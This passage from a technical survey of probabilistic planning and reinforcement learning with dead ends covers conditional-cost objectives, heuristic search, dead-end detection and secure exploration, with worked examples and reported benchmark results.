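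The conditional cost is an average over all successful runs, so a decision in one part of the model can depend on a part that the agent can no longer reach. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) show this in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* for an agent that maximizes its average reward over successful runs. Half of all runs go straight to the goal and earn r. In the other half, the agent can go to the goal for no further reward, or first earn 1 at a 50% risk of failure and, if it doesn't fail, choose again. The best policy takes the risk r + 2 times before going to the goal. When r is larger, a success with little reward lowers the average more, so the agent should take more risks, even though it can no longer earn r.

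This makes the problem hard in general. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the highest conditional reward exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard. If P ≠ PSPACE, as is widely believed, no algorithm can decide this for every model in time polynomial in the length of the model's description.

### Computing an SCC-SSP policy

Roche and colleagues assume that all costs are positive whole numbers and that the agent has a budget B, such as a battery charge or a deadline. They include the cost so far in the state, so "at the gate" becomes "at the gate, having spent 5". A run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. The new model has up to B + 1 copies of each ordinary state, but no loops, because the amount spent rises at every step. A planner can therefore compute all values in a single backward pass, starting from the states with the highest amount spent.

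Let P be a policy's success probability, and let V be its expected cost when failed runs count as 0. The conditional cost, V/P, is still difficult to minimise because a Bellman equation can minimise a sum of costs along a run, but not a ratio of two expectations.

Dinkelbach's method, from 1967, minimises the ratio V/P by solving a series of simpler problems. The planner guesses a conditional cost λ and looks for the policy that minimises V − λP among those that meet the requirement. If the minimum is negative, this policy has a conditional cost below λ, and its V/P becomes the next guess. If the minimum is 0, none of these policies has a conditional cost below λ, so the search ends.

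To enforce the required success probability, the planner gives every successful run an additional credit μ, so it minimises V − ΛP, where Λ = λ + μ. This is an ordinary planning problem in which a successful run costs its total minus Λ and a failed run costs 0. The planner adjusts μ until it finds two policies, one just below the required probability and one at or above it, and mixes them to meet the requirement exactly. An optimal policy never needs to mix more than two.

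The three routes show the whole calculation:

| Route | P | V | V − ΛP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.90 Λ |
| Corridor | 0.98 | 3.92 | 3.92 − 0.98 Λ |
| Ramp | 0.99 | 19.80 | 19.80 − 0.99 Λ |

Suppose the budget is 20, which is also the first guess for λ. The stairs have the lowest value when Λ is below 37.75, and the corridor has the lowest value just above that, so the planner mixes the two. The weight of the stairs is (0.98 − 0.95) / (0.98 − 0.90) = 0.375. The mixture has a V of 2.7875 and a P of 0.95, so the next guess for λ is 2.93. In the second round, the same mixture gives a minimum of 0, and the planner stops.

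### What the tests measured

Roche and colleagues compared SCC-SSP with two other methods on 16 problems, each with at least 1,000 states. In nine of them a car risked punctures on a road network, and in seven a swimmer crossed the river. One rival was S3P. The other minimised expected cost with a finite penalty, subject to the same required success probability. For each problem they tried 20 evenly spaced requirements and measured how far each method lowered the conditional cost below that of S3P:

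| Problems | Penalty with a constraint, average reduction | SCC-SSP, average reduction | SCC-SSP, largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road network (9) | 0–7% | 10–23% | 60% |
| River (7) | 0–40% | 23–50% | 61% |

The ranges are over the individual problems. SCC-SSP solved every problem in under five seconds, although adding the cost spent so far to each state increased the largest problem from 3,300 states to about 1.5 million. The penalty method took up to 51 seconds.

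In one road network, both methods returned policies with a success probability of 0.02, but the conditional cost was 28.4 for SCC-SSP and 39.8 for the penalty method. A policy that fails 98% of the time has little practical use, yet the reported averages include success requirements this low. Since the conditional cost falls as the required success probability is lowered, the averages probably overstate the gain for an operator who needs 90% or 95% success.

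Roche and colleagues concede that the comparison may seem unfair, because neither rival planner tries to minimise conditional cost. They reply that they know of no existing planner that does so under a required success probability. Otsubo had proposed an approximate method for this problem in 2024, which would have made a more informative comparison. The tests show that SCC-SSP minimises conditional cost well, but they don't establish whether conditional cost is the right thing to minimise.

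### When a run is worth more as a failure

Ignoring failed runs is risky when they have a real cost, as in Otsubo's robot test. In a second version of the test, hitting the wall cost 100 per step instead of 1. The policy that minimised conditional cost still hit the wall 264 times in 100,000 runs. The policy optimised over all runs never hit it, but had a slightly higher conditional cost (16.28 instead of 16.09) and collided with the obstacles more often.

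SCC-SSP has a further problem even when the cost of failures does not matter. A successful run contributes its cost minus Λ, and a failed run contributes 0, so failing gives a better result than succeeding at a cost above Λ.

Suppose half of a drone fleet's deliveries take 10 minutes, and the other half meet a headwind and take 100. All of them arrive, and the average time for completed deliveries is 55 minutes. If the required success probability is 0.9, the planner can lower this average to 50 minutes by abandoning one in five of the delayed deliveries. If the requirement is 0.5, it can abandon all the delayed deliveries and lower the average to 10 minutes, although no parcel arrives sooner.

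A designer can limit this by setting the requirement close to P*, not at the lowest level they would tolerate. GUBS avoids it altogether because a late success still earns the bonus K. Conditional cost is a good measure of how quickly a fleet delivers, but an operator who uses it as the objective should also check which runs the policy abandons.

### Choosing an objective

The table shows which of the three routes is optimal under each objective discussed so far. For the chance-constrained SSP, the dead end is marked as a failure state.

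| Situation | Objective | What the designer sets | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some policy is certain to succeed, and the agent must use one | Expected cost (SSP) | Nothing | No ranking |
| Only reaching the goal matters | MAXPROB | Nothing | Ramp |
| A failure has a known price, and the agent may give up | Finite penalty (fSSPUDE) | D = 100 | Corridor |
| Later costs really do matter less | Discounted cost | γ = 0.99 | Corridor |
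| No saving justifies extra risk, and only successful runs' costs matter | S3P or iSSPUDE | Nothing | Ramp |
| No saving justifies extra risk, and failed runs' costs matter too | MCMP | Nothing | Ramp |
| A saving can justify some risk, but a success should always beat a failure | GUBS | Utility exp(−0.1 × C), K = 19 | Corridor |
| A fixed share of the best success probability is enough, and all runs' costs matter | α-MCMP | α = 0.95 | Stairs 49%, corridor 51% |
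| The agent may enter certain harmful states only with a small probability | Chance-constrained SSP | Failure states, limit of 0.05 | Corridor, if the robot may not draw lots |
| There is a required success probability, and all runs' costs matter | Otsubo's all-runs version | Failure limit of 0.05 | Stairs 37.5%, corridor 62.5% |
| There is a required success probability, and only successful runs' costs matter | SCC-SSP | Required probability of 0.95 | Stairs 37.5%, corridor 62.5% |

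## Solving large problems and spotting dead ends early

The methods so far work on a complete list of states, but designers rarely write one. They usually describe a problem by naming the facts that can be true or false and the actions that change them. Each action has a precondition that determines when the agent can use it, and a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability and a list of the facts it makes true or false.

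A description made of true-or-false facts can be short even if the model is huge, because n facts allow up to 2^n states. A building with 50 doors, each open or shut, has about a million billion combinations. Storing one byte for each would take about a million gigabytes, even before the model includes a robot's position. A planner cannot search backwards through a graph of this size or sweep over all its states. It has to find a good policy while examining only a tiny part of the model, and it has to recognise dead ends without exploring every state reachable from them.

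### Following the policy that looks best

An agent with a known start state needs a policy only for the states it may reach. Heuristic search takes advantage of this. The planner gives each new state an optimistic value estimate, follows the actions that currently look best, and applies Bellman backups only to the states it encounters.

A well-known example is LRTDP (labelled real-time dynamic programming), which Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner published in 2003. It learns from simulated runs:

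1. Begin a run at the start state. In each state, update the estimate with a backup, take the action that now looks best, and draw one of its outcomes at random.
2. End the run on reaching a goal or a state already labelled "solved".
3. Go back through the states of the run, last one first. If the estimates have stopped changing in every state that the current policy can reach from there, label those states "solved". Otherwise, update them and begin a new run.
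4. Stop when the start state is solved.

Suppose a robot can cross a building through the east wing or the west wing. The initial cost estimates are 6 for the east and 15 for the west, and the true cost of the east is 10. The planner's runs go east, and the estimate for that route rises from 6 to 10 and settles. Because 10 is below 15, the planner never explores any rooms in the west wing.

Skipping them is safe because the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates a cost. The west wing's estimate is 15, so its true cost is at least 15 and it cannot be the better route. If its true cost were 7, an estimate of 15 would make the search miss the best policy. If its estimate were 8, the search would explore some of the west wing once the east looked worse than 8, then return to the east when the west looked worse than 10.

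Good admissible estimates of success probabilities are hard to find, and planners often start with 1 for every state. Steinmetz and colleagues explain that the search can still skip many states because lowering the value of just one outcome may be enough to reject an action. If an action leads to a dead end half the time, its success probability is at most 0.5. A planner that has found another action with a success probability of 0.6 need not explore what follows the first action's other outcome.

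### Where the search gets stuck

Dead ends can trap the search as well as the agent. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut costs 1 and leads with equal probability to the goal or to a cellar, a dead end where each step costs 1. The detour costs 10 and always reaches the goal.

If all estimates start at 0, the shortcut seems to cost 1. Each update raises the cellar's estimate by 1. When it passes 18, the shortcut's expected cost passes 1 + 0.5 × 18 = 10, and the search switches permanently to the detour. Kolobov and colleagues point out that heuristic search can therefore solve problems with avoidable dead ends, even though plain value iteration never converges on them.

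LRTDP may never switch actions. Its runs end only at a goal or a solved state, and the cellar contains neither. A run that enters the cellar keeps raising the estimate there and never returns to the start, where the higher estimate would change the choice of action. Limiting the length of each run fixes the problem in this example.

When dead ends are unavoidable, the planner has no detour to switch to. Even with a finite penalty D, the estimates rise as slowly as they do in value iteration. If D is 500 and the cellar has 1,000 rooms, the planner may make half a million updates to states that cannot lead to the goal, unless it recognises the cellar as a dead end.

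### Why replanning fails when a surprise is fatal

Another way to handle a large model is to ignore the probabilities. A replanner such as FF-Replan assumes each action has a single outcome, for example the most likely one. It finds a plan with an ordinary deterministic planner and replans whenever something unexpected happens. FF-Replan won the first probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, as the blogger treszkai (2018) recounts.

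Replanning works well at the jammed door because the robot is still outside after a failed push and can plan another. It works badly for the three routes. Success is the most likely outcome on each, so the replanner treats the stairs, the corridor and the ramp as equally reliable and takes the stairs because they cost least. It would do the same if the stairs failed 49% of the time. Replanning can't help after such a failure because no plan leads out of the dead end.

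*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) examined which problems have this property. In one of its examples, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, somebody will put the ladder back. Climbing down without it takes fewer steps but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A replanner treats both ways down as certain to work, so it picks the shorter one.

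Their best-known test problem, Triangle Tireworld, has the same conflict and can be made as large as the designer likes. A car has to cross a triangular network of one-way roads, and every move may puncture a tyre. After a puncture, the car can't go on unless there is a spare at its current location. The shortest route, along one side of the triangle, has no spares, while the longest, along the other two sides, has one at every stop.

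Suppose each move causes a puncture with probability 0.4. In the smallest triangle, the short route takes two moves and the long one takes four. A puncture on the last move does no harm because the car has already arrived, so the short route succeeds with probability 0.6. In a triangle where the short route takes 20 moves, it succeeds with probability 0.6^19, or about 1 in 16,000. A replanner takes the short route in both triangles, even though the long route is certain to succeed.

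Letting the planner choose from all possible outcomes of each action does not help. It would still choose "no puncture" every time, and it might rely on an outcome with a 1% probability if that made the plan shorter.

### Testing for dead ends by assuming good luck

A planner can test for dead ends by assuming good luck, although that assumption is dangerous when choosing a route. The test uses the all-outcomes determinisation, which replaces each action with several deterministic ones, one for each outcome, and lets the agent choose between them. If no plan reaches the goal even then, the state is a dead end. If a plan does exist, the state is not a dead end, because all the outcomes in the plan could happen.

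The full test is therefore exact, but it can be very slow. Deciding whether a deterministic plan exists is PSPACE-complete for compact descriptions, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Planners use faster tests that simplify the problem further. If the goal is unreachable in the simplified problem, it is also unreachable in the real one, so these tests are sound, meaning they never wrongly label a state a dead end. They are also incomplete, because they miss dead ends from which the goal is reachable only in the simplified problem.

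One common simplification assumes that once a fact is true, it stays true. Suppose a robot has to pass two turnstiles that each take a coin, and it cannot get more coins. If it starts with none, the simplified test correctly detects a dead end. If it starts with one, it still cannot pass both turnstiles, but the test misses this because in the simplified problem the robot keeps its coin after paying at the first.

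A limited budget makes many more dead ends detectable. The planner calculates a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal from a state, assuming the best possible luck, and discards the state if the bound exceeds the remaining budget. For example, if a courier robot has charge for 12 moves but needs at least 14 even if every door opens on the first push, it is in a dead end. If the lower bound is 10, the test is inconclusive.

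One method for computing such bounds, LM-cut, looks for landmarks, which are sets of actions from which every plan must use at least one. If every plan has to use one of two lifts, and the cheaper one costs 3, reaching the goal costs at least 3. LM-cut combines several landmarks without counting any cost twice.

Steinmetz and colleagues note that an ordinary deterministic planner would be impractical for this purpose. It would have to find the lowest-cost plan for each state, since finding a plan with cost 14 doesn't rule out one with cost 11.

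### Learning rules that explain many dead ends

Even a fast test for dead ends takes time if the planner runs it on millions of states, and many of these are dead ends for the same reason. *SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) gives the example of a Mars rover that has flipped upside down, which is a dead end wherever the rover is and whichever way its wheels point. A single rule, that an upside-down rover is in a dead end, covers all those states.

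Their program, SixthSense, learns such rules while another planner is running. They call the rules nogoods. A nogood is a combination of facts that makes a state a dead end whatever else is true. SixthSense finds one in four steps:

1. Collect conditions for success. It runs a fast deterministic planner from several states and works backwards through each plan to find the facts that the plan relied on. No state where those facts hold is a dead end. About 100 such conditions are enough.
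2. Guess a rule. A nogood must contradict every condition for success, so the program picks a fact from each condition and negates it. It prefers negations that are common among the dead ends already found.
3. Check the rule. The program merges the states that the rule covers into imaginary ones, in which facts that the rule leaves open are both true and false. It then tests whether the goal is within reach. If it isn't, even with so much freedom, every state the rule covers is a dead end.
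4. Shorten the rule by dropping one fact at a time, as long as it still passes the check.

Suppose two plans both needed a charged battery, but one needed the front door open and the other needed the back door open. The rules "the battery is flat" and "both doors are shut" each contradict both plans. If the robot can also get in through a window, the second rule is wrong, and step 3 rejects it.

Like the tests above, the check in step 3 is sound but may reject some correct rules. Step 2 needs very little data. The program first tries to learn a rule once it has ten dead ends. It then halves the number of new dead ends it waits for after each success and doubles it after each failure.

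The number of rules varies between problems. In Drive, a test problem in which a driver has to survive a trip through traffic, the single rule "the driver is not alive" covers every dead end, and SixthSense always found it from the first ten examples. Exploding Blocks World, in which an agent has to stack blocks that may explode, is harder. Once a block is destroyed, the agent can neither move it nor put anything on it. If the goal requires block 4 to stand on block 8, one rule is "block 8 is destroyed, and block 4 is not on it". These problems may contain millions of dead ends, but one or two dozen rules usually cover most of them.

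Kolobov and colleagues added SixthSense to two versions of LRTDP. One used quick estimates that missed many dead ends, and the other ran a full deterministic planner to evaluate states. On large problems, SixthSense cut memory use by up to 90% and planning time by 30–50%, and some problems became solvable for the first time. SixthSense itself almost never took more than 10% of the running time. On small problems, which took only seconds to solve, it sometimes made planning slower.

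Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann developed a related method, conflict-driven learning, for deterministic planning. If a search has explored everything beyond a state without finding the goal, that state is a dead end, even if the planner's quick test missed it. The planner then refines the test until it detects the state. The refined test also detects other dead ends the planner has not yet visited.

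A detector that learns from examples without a check can miss a dead end, which wastes the planner's time but doesn't change its answer, or it can label a live state a dead end, which is more serious because the planner may then discard the best policy. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 1% of live states, independently of one another, and the only way to the goal passes through 100 of them. The chance that it rejects none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Even a 1% error rate on live states is therefore too high for a planner that has to find P*, which is why SixthSense is designed never to reject a live state.

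A planner can also learn to avoid dead ends without a separate detector. In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) learn one policy for a family of deterministic problems, such as clearing a given block in any stack. They count a policy as safe only if it never reaches a dead end. Their algorithm generalises from sample plans and revises the policy until it is safe on the training problems and always has an action to take. This does not guarantee safety on larger problems, but the policy is a short list of readable rules, so a person may be able to prove it safe in general. Such a proof is much harder with a neural network.

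### Searching over visit counts

LRTDP stores one value per state, which is not enough if the designer limits a second quantity. For example, a rescue drone may have to find people quickly while keeping its expected battery use below a limit. Whether it can take a fast but wasteful action in one place depends on how often it reaches that place and how much battery the policy uses everywhere else.

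The linear program over visit counts from the section on strict priority handles such limits easily. The expected battery use is the sum of x(s, a) times the battery used by action a in state s, and the limit adds one linear constraint. But the program has variables for every state that the agent could reach. i-dual, an algorithm by Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, builds it up gradually:

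1. Begin with a small model that contains only the start state.
2. Treat the states at the edge of the model as temporary goals. A run that ends at one incurs optimistic estimates of its remaining costs, one for each quantity.
3. Solve the linear program for this small model, including the limits.
4. Find the edge states that the solution sends any runs to, and add the states that each of their actions may lead to.
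5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all runs end at real goals or in dead ends.

In the three-route example, suppose the limit on the failure probability is 0.05 and the planner has explored the stairs and the corridor but not the ramp. It has a lower bound of 15 on the ramp's cost and optimistically assumes that the ramp never fails. Mixing the stairs and the corridor costs 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 4 ≈ 2.88, while mixing the stairs and the ramp equally would cost at least 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 15 = 8. The first mix costs less, so the solution sends no runs to the ramp and i-dual never explores it.

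In the published version, a run that ends in a dead end adds a finite penalty to each quantity. The limits apply to averages, so a single run can still use more battery than the limit allows. If all the estimates are admissible, the final policy is optimal. If the estimate of the main cost is too high, the policy still stays within the limits but may not minimize that cost. If an estimate of a limited quantity is too high, i-dual may fail to find a policy even though one exists.

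Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full linear program. In a version of Exploding Blocks World with five blocks and a limit on explosions, i-dual took about 10 seconds instead of 849, and explored about 3,500 states instead of 343,000. With six or more blocks, the full program solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, while i-dual solved most of them.

In a building with one lift, however, the full program was faster than i-dual. With one hidden passenger and four known ones, it took 3.5 seconds on average, while i-dual with its fastest admissible estimates took 187 seconds. These models had fewer than 40,000 states, so listing them all was faster than searching selectively. With two lifts, i-dual still solved fewer problems than the full program unless it used estimates that were sometimes too high. With those estimates, it could solve problems with up to three lifts,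 but its solutions were not guaranteed to be optimal.

### A finite penalty or strict priority

The choice of objective also affects how long planning takes. In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues compared the finite-penalty form, fSSPUDE, with iSSPUDE, which puts the chance of success first. They used 21 competition problems, 6 from Exploding Blocks World and 15 from Drive. With the penalty D set to 500, solving the finite-penalty form produced equally good policies at least ten times faster on every problem.

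Raising the penalty D a millionfold, to 500 million, increased the planning time by at most a factor of 1.5. The planner used SixthSense and another heuristic to recognise most dead ends and set their cost to D in one step, so their estimates did not have to rise gradually to the higher penalty. When all estimates started at 0 instead, planning took orders of magnitude longer.

The difference between the two forms was largest when P* at the start was 1. To solve the iSSPUDE form, the planner first had to compute P*, which it did with FRET. If every state has a success probability of 1, all actions are tied for best, so to look for traps FRET has to build a graph of every state the agent could reach, which heuristic search is meant to avoid. The finite-penalty planner skips this step because the option to quit guarantees that a proper policy exists.

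### What makes MAXPROB planners faster

In 2016, Steinmetz and colleagues removed much of this bottleneck and tested many combinations of search methods and dead-end tests on 1,089 MAXPROB problems, giving each planner 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. The results are ten years old, so they are a better guide to which ideas help than to which planner is fastest today.

In 925 of the problems, no state could recur, mostly because of a limited budget. The planners solved the following numbers of them:

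| Planner | No dead-end test | LM-cut | Simplified model, limited size | Simplified model, any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 546 | 658 | 627 | 533 |
| LRTDP | 581 | 718 | 661 | 555 |

The tests in the last two columns merge similar states into a smaller model and look for dead ends there. With no limit on the smaller model's size, this method detects every dead end, but building the model took so long that the planners solved fewer problems than with no test. LM-cut misses some dead ends but was the best choice overall.

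Across all 1,089 problems, heuristic search solved about 9% more than value iteration when neither had a dead-end test, and about 12% more when both did. The two techniques reinforce each other, as 18 Exploding Blocks problems with a budget show. The planners visited these numbers of states on average (geometric mean):

| Planner | No dead-end test | LM-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 1,100,000 | 42,000 |
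| LRTDP | 118,000 | 1,400 |

LM-cut alone reduced the number of states by a factor of about 26, and search alone by a factor of about 9. Together they reduced it by a factor of nearly 800, because the search also uses the detected dead ends to reject actions that may lead to them.

Visiting fewer states did not always save time. Value iteration updates each state only once if no state can recur, whereas LRTDP may return to the same state many times. Value iteration was often faster than LRTDP on the problems that value iteration could solve. Value iteration failed only when it ran out of time or memory while building the graph.

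The best method for Triangle Tireworld grouped states that behave the same way and ran value iteration on the groups. It solved triangles with sides of up to 74, compared with 20 in the competition and 70 for the best earlier solver. It also gave optimal policies when the car had a limited budget, whereas the earlier solver is optimal only if success can be certain.

The other 164 problems had loops, so heuristic search needed FRET. Steinmetz and colleagues changed FRET's graph to include only the action that the current policy takes in each state, rather than every action tied for best. A trap outside this graph doesn't matter unless a later policy enters it, and FRET can eliminate it then. With each algorithm using its best dead-end test, value iteration solved 83 problems, heuristic search with the original FRET solved 84, and heuristic search with the new version solved 108.

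On eight Tireworld problems, the change cut the average number of states visited from about a million to a few hundred. But the new version can need many more rounds, because it removes fewer traps in each. On four delivery problems, it took over 20,000 rounds on average instead of 11 and was more than four times slower, even though it visited only a sixth as many states.

The new results also corrected an earlier conclusion. In 2011, Kolobov and colleagues had reported that FRET solved six Exploding Blocks problems and value iteration only four, but they had given only FRET a dead-end test. With such a test, value iteration also solved six. The new version of FRET solved up to 15.

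When the planners only had to determine whether P* reached a threshold, stopping early allowed them to solve 8% more problems at a threshold of 0.2 and 7% more at 0.9. Thresholds in between were harder. It is usually easy to show that P* reaches a low threshold, and often easy to show that it falls short of a high one, but when the threshold is close to P*, the planner has to compute P* almost exactly.

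The exception was a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, where P* was usually small. The planners could quickly show that an attacker's chance of success was below 0.2, but took much longer to show that it was below 0.1.

Finding a good policy was often much quicker than proving it was the best. One planner ignored upper bounds and searched in depth for ways to reach the goal. On all but the easiest problems that both it and LRTDP solved, it found an optimal policy in about two thirds of LRTDP's time on average. But unless that policy was certain to reach the goal, the planner then had to explore every remaining state to prove that no other policy was better, and it often ran out of memory.

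## Learning about dead ends when training failures are affordable

The planners in the last section take the probability of every outcome as input. If these probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience, and it finds most dead ends by getting stuck in them. This does little harm in a simulator, or if someone can carry a robot back to the start. The agent can also learn from records of past failures without causing new ones.

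### Learning from single steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from the costs or rewards that follow its actions. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. This is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the learner adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ C(s, a) + min over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

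The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is a Bellman backup that uses the next state s′ that occurred instead of averaging over all possible next states.

Suppose the robot at the jammed door estimates the cost of pushing at 1.6 and the cost of the detour at 3, and α is 0.1. If a push opens the door, the bracket is 1 and the estimate falls to 1.54. If the push fails, the bracket is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and the estimate rises to 1.70. The two new estimates average 1.62, which is slightly closer than 1.6 to the correct value of 2. In an SSP, Q-learning converges to the correct values without discounting, as long as the learner keeps trying every action and lowers α at a suitable rate. Yu and Bertsekas prove convergence for a related family of methods.

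This fails when there are dead ends. If a dead end has a single action that costs 1 and leaves the state unchanged, the bracket is always 1 more than the current estimate, so the estimate rises by α at every step. Lowering α over time does not stop the rise, because the learning rates must add up to infinity for the other estimates to converge, and the dead end's estimate grows by that sum.

When dead ends are unavoidable, the growing estimate for a dead end also raises the estimate for the start state. In the three-route example, the dead end's estimate acts like a penalty D that keeps rising, so the learner's policy depends on how long it has trained. The policy takes the stairs at first, then switches to the corridor and finally to the ramp.

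Discounting keeps the estimates finite, but it implicitly penalizes failure, as the section on penalties showed. It can also lead a learner whose only reward is 1 at the goal to prefer a riskier route. Suppose a short route takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while a long one takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.88 and the long one 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the learner chooses the short route.

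How close γ must be to 1 depends on the model, so a designer who doesn't know the model can't work it out. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that no translation of success probability into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimal policies in every unknown model.

### Q-learning with a finite penalty

The finite penalty D of Kolobov and colleagues also works for learners. The learner caps the target value in each update at D, so no cost estimate settles above D. With enough training, it makes the same choices as a planner that uses the same D.

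*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) outlines this change for a learner that builds a model of its environment. It also says the learner must be able to reset when it gets stuck, because capping the estimate for a dead end doesn't get the robot out.

Pereira and de Barros presented two algorithms for SSPs with dead ends in August 2026. Finite-Penalty Q-learning belongs to this approach. The other, Dual Dyna-Q, also learns a model. In the original Dyna-Q, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the learner records the outcome of each real step and uses the record to practise on simulated steps. "Dual" probably refers to the linear program over visit counts from the section on strict priority, which is the dual of the usual program over state values.

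A learned model should help most where estimates rise slowly. If D is 100, α is 0.1 and the estimate for a dead end starts at 0, the learner needs about 1,000 updates there before the estimate is close to D. With a model, it can make most of these updates from simulated steps instead of taking 1,000 real ones in the dead end. Starting every estimate at D would also avoid the slow rise, but untried actions would then look as bad as giving up, so a learner that favors low estimates might stick with the first route that worked.

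Pereira and de Barros tested both algorithms on grid navigation and on planning problems described by facts and actions, like those in the last section. The algorithms reached the goal reliably and at low cost. On problems with dead ends, they clearly outperformed discounted learners and standard learners without a model.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals*, Polar, Delgado and Freire use the bounded utilities of GUBS as the learner's objective instead of a finite penalty. They note that reinforcement learning research has paid little attention to the trade-off between cost and the chance of success.

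### Why no number of trials is always enough

Ideally, a learner could stop after a known number of trials, knowing that its policy is probably close to the best. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. No algorithm can give one for the probability of reaching the goal without some prior knowledge of the model.

For example, suppose a robot is in a lobby with two buttons. One opens the door to the goal and the other locks it permanently, but each press takes effect with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing. The robot reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the first button, and never reaches it if it keeps pressing the second.

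If p is 0.00001, a learner that presses the buttons 1,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing happen, in which case it has to guess which button is which. More presses would help for this value of p, but for any number of presses, some smaller p would still leave the learner guessing.

Discounted learners avoid this problem because they give little weight to distant events. With a γ of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, even the correct button has a value below 0.001, so choosing the wrong one barely reduces the discounted return.

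Learning can come with a guarantee if the learner knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible outcome. Suppose that bound is 0.01. If a button has any effect, the chance of seeing none in 299 presses is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. After 299 presses without effect, the learner can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the button does nothing. If the bound is 0.001, it needs 2,995 presses.

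Designers rarely know such a bound, so Palasamudram and colleagues have the learner guess it, and make the guess more cautious over time. Their algorithm works in stages. In stage k, it uses 1/2^k as its guess for the lowest probability in the model, as the error it tolerates in the success probability, and as the risk it accepts of exceeding that error. Each stage has four steps:

1. Simulate many runs, mostly with the actions that looked best in the previous stage but sometimes with random ones. End a run at the goal, or when it seems to be stuck in an end component.
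2. Estimate the probability of each outcome and subtract a margin of error.
3. Collapse the end components and calculate lower and upper bounds on the success probability by interval iteration.
4. Output the policy that looks best, and begin the next stage.

Subtracting the margins in step 2 leaves some probability unassigned. The learner counts it as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound. For example, suppose an action has led to the goal in 750 of 1,000 trials and to a dead end in 250. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.043, so the learner assigns 0.707 to the goal and 0.207 to the dead end, which leaves 0.086 unassigned. The success probability then lies between 0.707 and 0.793.

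Eventually the guess falls below the true lowest probability, and with enough runs per stage, each later policy is near-optimal with the stated confidence. A finite model has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between the best value among them and the next best. Once the tolerated error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy is optimal. The accepted risks, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail to produce a near-optimal policy.

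So from some stage onwards, the learner produces only optimal policies. This is stronger than usual convergence, which allows a learner's policies to stay slightly suboptimal forever as long as they keep improving. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the gap and the lowest probability, and it knows neither.

The guaranteed minimum for the gap is too small to help in practice. For a model with 10 states and 2 actions, in which all probabilities are multiples of 1/10, Palasamudram and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of about 10⁻⁵⁸. The tolerated error doesn't fall below that until stage 193.

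In tests, good policies appeared much sooner. The researchers ran a version with some practical adjustments on nine standard verification problems, ten times each. In the median case, the policy's success probability settled at stage 2. On one problem, the bounds began to close only around stage 16, so the learner had found an optimal policy long before it could have shown that the policy was optimal. On another problem, P* was 0, which makes every policy optimal, so that result is little evidence of how well the algorithm works.

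### Trying risky actions less often

A learner that explores at random may spend most of its training in dead ends. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) consider problems where the rewards are far from the start and many actions on the way lead to dead ends. They call this the bridge effect, after an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If each random move has a 50% chance of taking the agent off the bridge, its chance of surviving 25 moves is about 1 in 34 million.

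They assume that a run from a dead end eventually reaches a bad terminal state, such as the bottom of the ravine. The learner gets a signal there but not when it enters the dead end, which may happen many steps earlier. This definition of a dead end is narrower than the one used so far, since it excludes a robot that roams a cellar for ever. With a time limit on each run, it would include such cases.

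Under the security condition, if an action leads to a dead end with probability p, the learner may choose it with probability at most 1 − p. For example, the learner may choose an action at most 20% of the time if it has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, and must never choose it if it is certain to lead to one.

The learner doesn't know these probabilities, but it can estimate a suitable limit by Q-learning. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application by two of the paper's authors, describes the method. The learner keeps a separate set of values q(s, a), with a reward of −1 for entering a bad terminal state, 0 otherwise, and no discounting.

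A run that enters a dead end is certain to collect the −1 exactly once, so every dead end has the value −1. Any other state has some value v(s′) between −1 and 0. If we count bad terminal states as dead ends, the correct value of an action is

q(s, a) = −(probability of a dead end) + Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the other next states. None of its terms is positive, so q(s, a) is at most −(probability of a dead end). It follows that

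1 + q(s, a) ≤ 1 − (probability of a dead end).

A learner that never chooses an action with a probability above 1 + q(s, a) therefore meets the security condition. Discounting would break this guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a dead end 100 steps before the crash would have a value of about −0.37, so the learner could still have a 63% chance of choosing an action that leads straight there.

The simplest way to apply the limits is the secure random walk, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to its limit. Here is an example with three actions, assuming that the agent can avoid all bad terminal states after any outcome other than a dead end:

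| Action | Probability of a dead end | Limit, 1 + q | Uniform random choice | Secure random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.625 |
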